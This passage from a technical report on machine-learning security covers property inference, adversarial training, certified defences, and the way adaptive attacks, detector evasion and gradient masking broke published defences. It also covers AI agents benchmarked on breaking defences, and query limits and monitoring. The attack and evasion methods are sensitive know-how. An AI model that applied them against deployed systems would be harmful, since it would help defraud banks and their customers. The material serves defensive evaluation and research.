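In *property inference*, the attacker tries to learn a property of the training data as a whole, such as the share of payments that are fraudulent. In the original method, from 2015, the attacker trains shadow models, some on datasets that have the property and others on datasets that don't. The attacker then trains another model, called a *meta-classifier*, to tell the two groups of models apart by their parameters, and applies it to the target model's parameters.

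This worked poorly on neural networks because they have so many parameters. The order of the neurons also adds confusion, since swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the parameters without changing the outputs. In 2018, Ganju and colleagues addressed this with a representation that ignores the order of the neurons. According to *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (2025), this made attacks on deep networks much more successful.

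Newer versions only need to query the model. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), the attacker trains shadow models on data with different proportions of the property, sends them all the same inputs, and trains the meta-classifier on their outputs. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes a related attack that tests whether the training data contained any records of a certain kind.

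An attacker with suitable shadow models could estimate the share of fraud in a model's training data from its outputs alone, because that share affects the scores. Suppose a bank trains one logistic regression model on data with 1% fraud and another on data with 10%, and the two datasets are otherwise alike. The odds of fraud are 11 times as high in the second dataset, so the second model gives every payment 11 times the odds that the first does. A payment that scores 5% on the first model scores about 37% on the second. The share in the training data may not be the bank's real fraud rate, however, because many developers remove legitimate payments or duplicate fraudulent ones to make the data more balanced.

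Property inference can work even when attribute inference is nearly useless. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that errors about individuals can average out over a large group. Suppose an attacker guesses correctly for 55% of the people who have a trait and 55% of those who don't. Each guess is barely better than chance, but by correcting for the known error rate, the attacker can use guesses about 10,000 people to estimate the share who have the trait, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

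Domingo-Ferrer argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk, because a fact about a whole dataset rarely reveals anything about one person. He makes an exception for data that comes from only one or a few people, such as health measurements from one phone. His argument is convincing for privacy, but a company may still want to keep such facts from competitors, and differential privacy doesn't prevent them from leaking.

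### Which attacks need the model's weights

The table compares what a red team can do through an ordinary prediction interface with what it can do with the model's weights.

| Attack | Prediction interface | Model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Possible, but often no better than imputation | Most helpful when the attacker has little data |
| Model inversion | Possible, sometimes with labels alone | Much faster for simple gradient attacks |
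| Recovering training images | Not possible with the methods above | Required |
| Property inference | Possible with shadow models | Required by the original method |

Attribute inference takes the fewest queries. The attacks on the survey trees needed only two or four per person, so query limits would hardly slow them down. To test whether training images can be recovered, the team needs the model file, either from the owner or through a security gap like the one Microsoft's team found in its Azure service. For both attribute and membership inference, the owner should also supply similar records from outside the training data.

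## Defences against evasion and how far they work

An owner can defend a model against evasion by training it on examples of attacks, proving that small changes to an input won't alter its answer, or adding checks around the model that make attacks harder to carry out. Differential privacy has a different purpose, which is to protect the model's training data.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify altered inputs correctly. It treats training as a contest between an attacker and the model's owner:

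min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget ε that raises the loss L the most. In the outer part, the owner chooses weights θ that keep the loss low even after that change. E is the average over the training images x and their labels y. If ε is zero, this is ordinary training.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10:

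1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD, moving each colour value by 2/255 per step and never more than 8/255 from the original.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the model with its new weights.

In step 3, they also gave some weight to the unaltered images, which lets a developer trade some robustness for accuracy on them. Step 4 matters because a model can learn to recognise one fixed attack without becoming robust to others, as the credit model trained on the fast gradient sign method apparently did.

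The ten attack steps make each training step take about nine times as much computation. Robust models also benefit from larger networks and far more data. The best model in this study trained on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That range makes sense only if it includes more than the attack steps.

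Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, because it makes the model ignore weak but useful evidence. Suppose a faint pattern in a photograph averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs. Thousands of such patterns together could separate cats from dogs very well. But with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, an attacker can lower the cat average to −0.011, so the patterns indicate a dog. A robust model has to rely on stronger features, even if there are fewer of them. Ilyas and colleagues call these faint patterns non-robust features.

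### How robust the best image models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image models, tests each model with AutoAttack and also records any lower score from a stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with undefended ones. The table shows the top model for each image collection.

| Images | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
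|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 results come from the leaderboard as of April 2026. Its top model was two years old, and Bunzel found in July that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

Robust models are less accurate on unaltered images than undefended ones, but the size of the gap depends on which models are compared. When Bunzel compared robust and undefended models of exactly the same design, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The top robust model on CIFAR-10 is only about one point less accurate than an ordinary undefended network, which classifies 94.8% of unaltered images correctly, but the robust model is much larger and had far more training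 data. It makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best undefended model, which misclassifies one image in 200.

The ImageNet figure of 62.1% may be too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone and stronger attacks have lowered the scores of similar models. The leaderboard also leaves out some published models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

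All these figures cover one kind of change, and a model trained to resist small L∞ changes may fail against another, such as rotating the image. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an overview of robustness testing, describes a 2023 study that tried nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, on 16 defended models. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing. The billion-parameter model did improve on earlier L∞-trained models by about 13 or 14 points against L1 and L2 attacks, which it had not trained on, so scale seems to help somewhat with unfamiliar attacks.

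### Why progress slowed

The model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.0% on CIFAR-10. By October 2020 the best figure had reached 65.9%, but the next eight points took almost four years. Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record of 73.7%, wanted to know whether more computing power would close the remaining gap. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

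loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β, and also let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

The formula helped them train more efficiently than earlier researchers, who had used too little data and networks that were too large. Given the same computing budget as an earlier record holder, a network less than a third the size scored about one point higher. But the formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors about 3,000 years.

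To find out why accuracy would level off, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer matched their labels. Some had been altered so much that they showed a recognisable animal of the wrong kind. Without those 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

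The study was small, and the researchers judged their own model's mistakes. The attack was designed to fool the network, not people, so 90.5% doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them. Still, the study is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 allows some changes that a classifier shouldn't be expected to ignore, and that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

In June 2024, developers added a component called MeanSparse to the record model and reported 75.3% accuracy under attack. A stronger attack later reduced that to 73.1%, slightly below the original model's score. The lack of newer entries doesn't prove that adversarial training has reached its limit, since researchers may have moved on to other problems.

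### Guarantees from random noise

Robust accuracy measures performance only against the attacks that testers have tried. *Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size, measured in L2 distance. Cohen and colleagues established it in 2019 as a way to certify this kind of robustness. The owner makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value, classifies the copies, and returns the most common label.

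Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. All the other labels together then have a probability of 1 − p, so the runner-up can't have more than that. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the radius is about 1.16.

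The guarantee works because a small change to the input barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the probability of the original label can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In this example, the figure is 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at a distance of 1, and 50% at 1.16. Beyond 1.16, another label could become the most probable.

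| p | Radius, σ = 0.25 | Radius, σ = 0.5 | Radius, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |

More noise gives a larger radius only if the model can still classify the noisy images. Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 would shrink the radius if it reduced p from 99% to below about 88%.

The owner also has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the owner can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100 copies, the radius is only 0.75. Guaranteeing a radius large enough to be useful therefore requires running the model hundreds or thousands of times for each input.

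The certificate guarantees that the label won't change, but the label may still be wrong. The guarantee also applies only within a given L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.16 covers L∞ changes up to about 5/255, which is less than the standard L∞ test allows, since changes in that test can reach an L2 distance of 1.74. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the same radius covers L∞ changes of less than 1/255, because the change is spread over many more values. Stickers, crops and small rotations usually change an image by far more than the radius. For a payment, distance is a poor measure of what a thief can realistically change, and adding noise to a card type makes little sense.

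### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove that no change within the budget can alter a model's answer. One method calculates the range of values each neuron could take. If a neuron computes 2a − b, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The method carries these ranges forward through the network. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label, no attack within the budget can succeed.

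The ranges become too wide in deep networks, because the method treats each value as if it varied independently of the others. Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but this greatly reduces its accuracy. RobustBench lists a five-layer network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.2% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.6%, so the true figure lies between the two. But the network classified only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly.

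A proof can also be wrong if the software that produces it has a bug. Talluri describes a test called SoundnessBench that found bugs in three established verification programs.

### Why so many defences failed

Researchers have broken many defences that seemed to work when published. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later research showed to be ineffective. Researchers broke many in batches: ten in 2017, eight in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022.

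Many of these defences made attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples, usually by hiding the gradient. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few values before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The gradient is then zero, so PGD can't use it to choose a direction. But rounding leaves the image nearly the same, so an attacker can apply it when computing the model's output and ignore it when computing the gradient. An attack designed for a particular defence is called *adaptive*.

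MeanSparse has a similar weakness. It replaces small variations in the network's internal features with their average, which flattens the gradient. The table compares results for MeanSparse and another added component, a neural ODE block, before and after an adaptive attack. All the models come from RobustBench.

| Added component | AutoAttack | Best attack so far | Original model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
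| MeanSparse, 2024 record model, CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse, a 2023 model, CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| MeanSparse, another 2023 model, CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| Neural ODE block, a 2021 model, CIFAR-10 | 71.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |

In all four cases, the component seemed to add one to five points of robustness but actually left the model slightly less robust. The attack on the neural ODE block was especially simple. It included adversarial images made for the original model, many of which also fooled the new one.

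Detectors have a different weakness. A detector is a second model that looks for signs of an attack and rejects suspicious inputs. An attacker who knows about it can try to fool both models at once, by maximising

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · D(x + δ)

where D is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. The ten defences that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 were all detectors.

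Random defences can also mislead testers who run too few trials. Suppose a defence changes each input at random before classifying it, and a certain adversarial image gets through 10% of the time. A tester who tries the image once will probably conclude that the defence works, but an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Testers made this mistake with *diffusion purification*, which uses an image generator to clean an image before classifying it, and they also computed the gradients incorrectly. According to Talluri, its robustness collapsed in 2025 when researchers corrected both errors, even in versions that took a majority vote over several cleaned images.

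By 2020, most developers knew that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks. That year, Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences whose developers had tried to do so, and got past all of them. One defence kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so that tiny changes to the image made the loss jump unpredictably. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the loss over many nearby points to find its overall slope, and used this to reduce the robust accuracy of one such network to 0.16%. Their attacks were usually simpler than the developers' own, which were often complicated and didn't target the most important part of the defence.

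No fixed set of attacks can replace adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Talluri cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack, a standard fixed set, on 16 of 20 defended models. RobustBench therefore invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and it excludes some types of defence, such as those that use randomness, because its standard test can't measure them reliably. But designing an adaptive attack takes an expert a lot of time, and few companies that buy or build a defence have one.

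### What AI agents can do

AI agents could reduce the work these tests take. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether language models can break defences on their own. They started with 211 published defences that had code available, but could get the code running for only 46 of the papers, which gave them 51 working defences. They added 24 simplified ones from an online course. An agent receives a description of the defence and its code, and must produce adversarial images that get past it.

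In an early version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the final version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. Success on simplified problems was a poor guide to success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 75% and 79% of the exercises, but Sonnet broke only 13% of the real defences, while Opus 4 broke 30%.

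These models are far behind those of late 2026, so 37% is best read as a minimum. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since invented attacks that outperform more than 30 existing ones. Those attacks target language models, but the agents' process of proposing, testing and improving methods should also work against image classifiers, because success is easy to measure automatically.

AI agents can already run standard tests cheaply. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three language models written instructions for auditing models that predict medical outcomes. The audit included the fast gradient sign method, membership inference and a boundary attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, for less than a dollar per run, while GPT-4o completed 11. The instructions specified every attack in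 advance, so a model that passes such an audit could still fail against an attack designed for it.

### Measures around the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should rely on measures outside the model. They reviewed eight well-known cases, including the attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint, and thought robust machine learning should be part of the remedy in only two. In one of the others, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government face check and issue fraudulent invoices worth $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key to sign their invoices. That would have stopped the fraud even if the face recognition model was easy to fool.

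Most of the evidence for such measures comes from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

*Limits on queries* work best when the model returns little information. A limit of 50 queries per account would stop fewer than half of Square Attack's attempts on a ResNet-50 that returns scores. HopSkipJump, which needs only labels, would reach that limit during its first estimate of the gradient. An attacker with many accounts can get around a limit, and an attacker with a good substitute model may need only one query. Raff and colleagues suggest making accounts harder to get, for example by requiring a credit card.

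*Less detailed outputs* have slowed every attack that relied on the missing details but stopped few of them. For example, attackers can still copy or evade a model using only the labels it returns. Owners lose little by hiding scores that customers don't need, such as those in Proofpoint's email headers.

*Query monitoring* looks for patterns that honest users rarely produce. The HopSkipJump attack, for example, sends long series of almost identical images. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation service customer who seems to live in France but never translates to or from French. They don't measure how often monitoring catches attackers or annoys honest customers. Monitoring can't detect work that an attacker does on a substitute model, and an attacker can make queries less conspicuous by spreading them over several accounts.

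*Independent rules* help only if they catch attacks that the model misses. Suppose a model misses 60% of attacks and a rule misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 30% of attacks get past both. If the rule catches only attacks that the model also catches, the figure stays at 60%. Carminati and colleagues' experiment with bank transfers shows how far mistakes can overlap. The random forest missed just over 60% of the attacker's transfers. If each check were independent, about 10% of five-transfer series would have escaped detection, but 32% did.

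*Identity checks* make an attack riskier or more expensive, however the attacker alters the model's input. The evidence for these checks comes from cases like the Chinese invoices, not from experiments. They do nothing against criminals who have taken over a real customer's account, as in Carminati and colleagues' experiment.

*Frequent retraining* is meant to make an attacker's knowledge out of date. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. But in an experiment by Carminati and colleagues, having old data hardly hindered the attacker. The frauds in that experiment were artificial, though, and real ones might have changed more over the years. Retraining on undetected frauds can also make a model worse.

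Human review is the main reason some attacks fail in practice. Cartella and colleagues tested a commercial detector that accepted few altered frauds without human review, but they didn't report how many of the rest reviewers would have caught. Reviewers who see only the highest-scoring payments will miss a successful evasion, so it helps to check a random sample of decisions too, as Raff and colleagues recommend.

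### When a robust model is worth having

Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for the most exposed systems at banks, in governments and at companies whose models are built into other firms' products. They say that banks face a constant threat because a successful attack pays so well, so a fraud detector is close to being one of these exceptions. They also make an exception for software that customers install, such as antivirus programs, because an attacker can study it on their own computer without limits on queries. An attacker can do the same with a stolen model file.

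The case made by Raff and colleagues has weaknesses. They assigned the likelihood and cost of each type of attack by judgement, not from data. They also described general methods for making models robust as reasonably effective for images, with diffusion purification as one of their two examples. More importantly, attackers tend to choose the easiest method available, so attacks on the model become more attractive if ordinary security improves, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge.

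Random checks can help an owner decide whether to use a robust model. If reviewers examine 3,000 random decisions and find no attacks, the owner can be about 95% confident that attacks make up no more than 0.1% of all decisions. Suppose the rate is 0.1%, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, and a robust version would be 8 points less accurate, about the average loss that Bunzel found on CIFAR-10. Under the assumptions of Raff and colleagues' calculation, the robust model is worth having only if a successful attack does about 92 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That much harm is unlikely for a service that sorts holiday photographs but quite possible for a bank that approves large transfers.

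The true threshold is higher, because the calculation assumes that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs, and even the best CIFAR-10 model is 20 points less accurate on attacks. The reviewers must also be able to recognise an attack, which is much easier with an altered stop sign than with a fraudulent payment.
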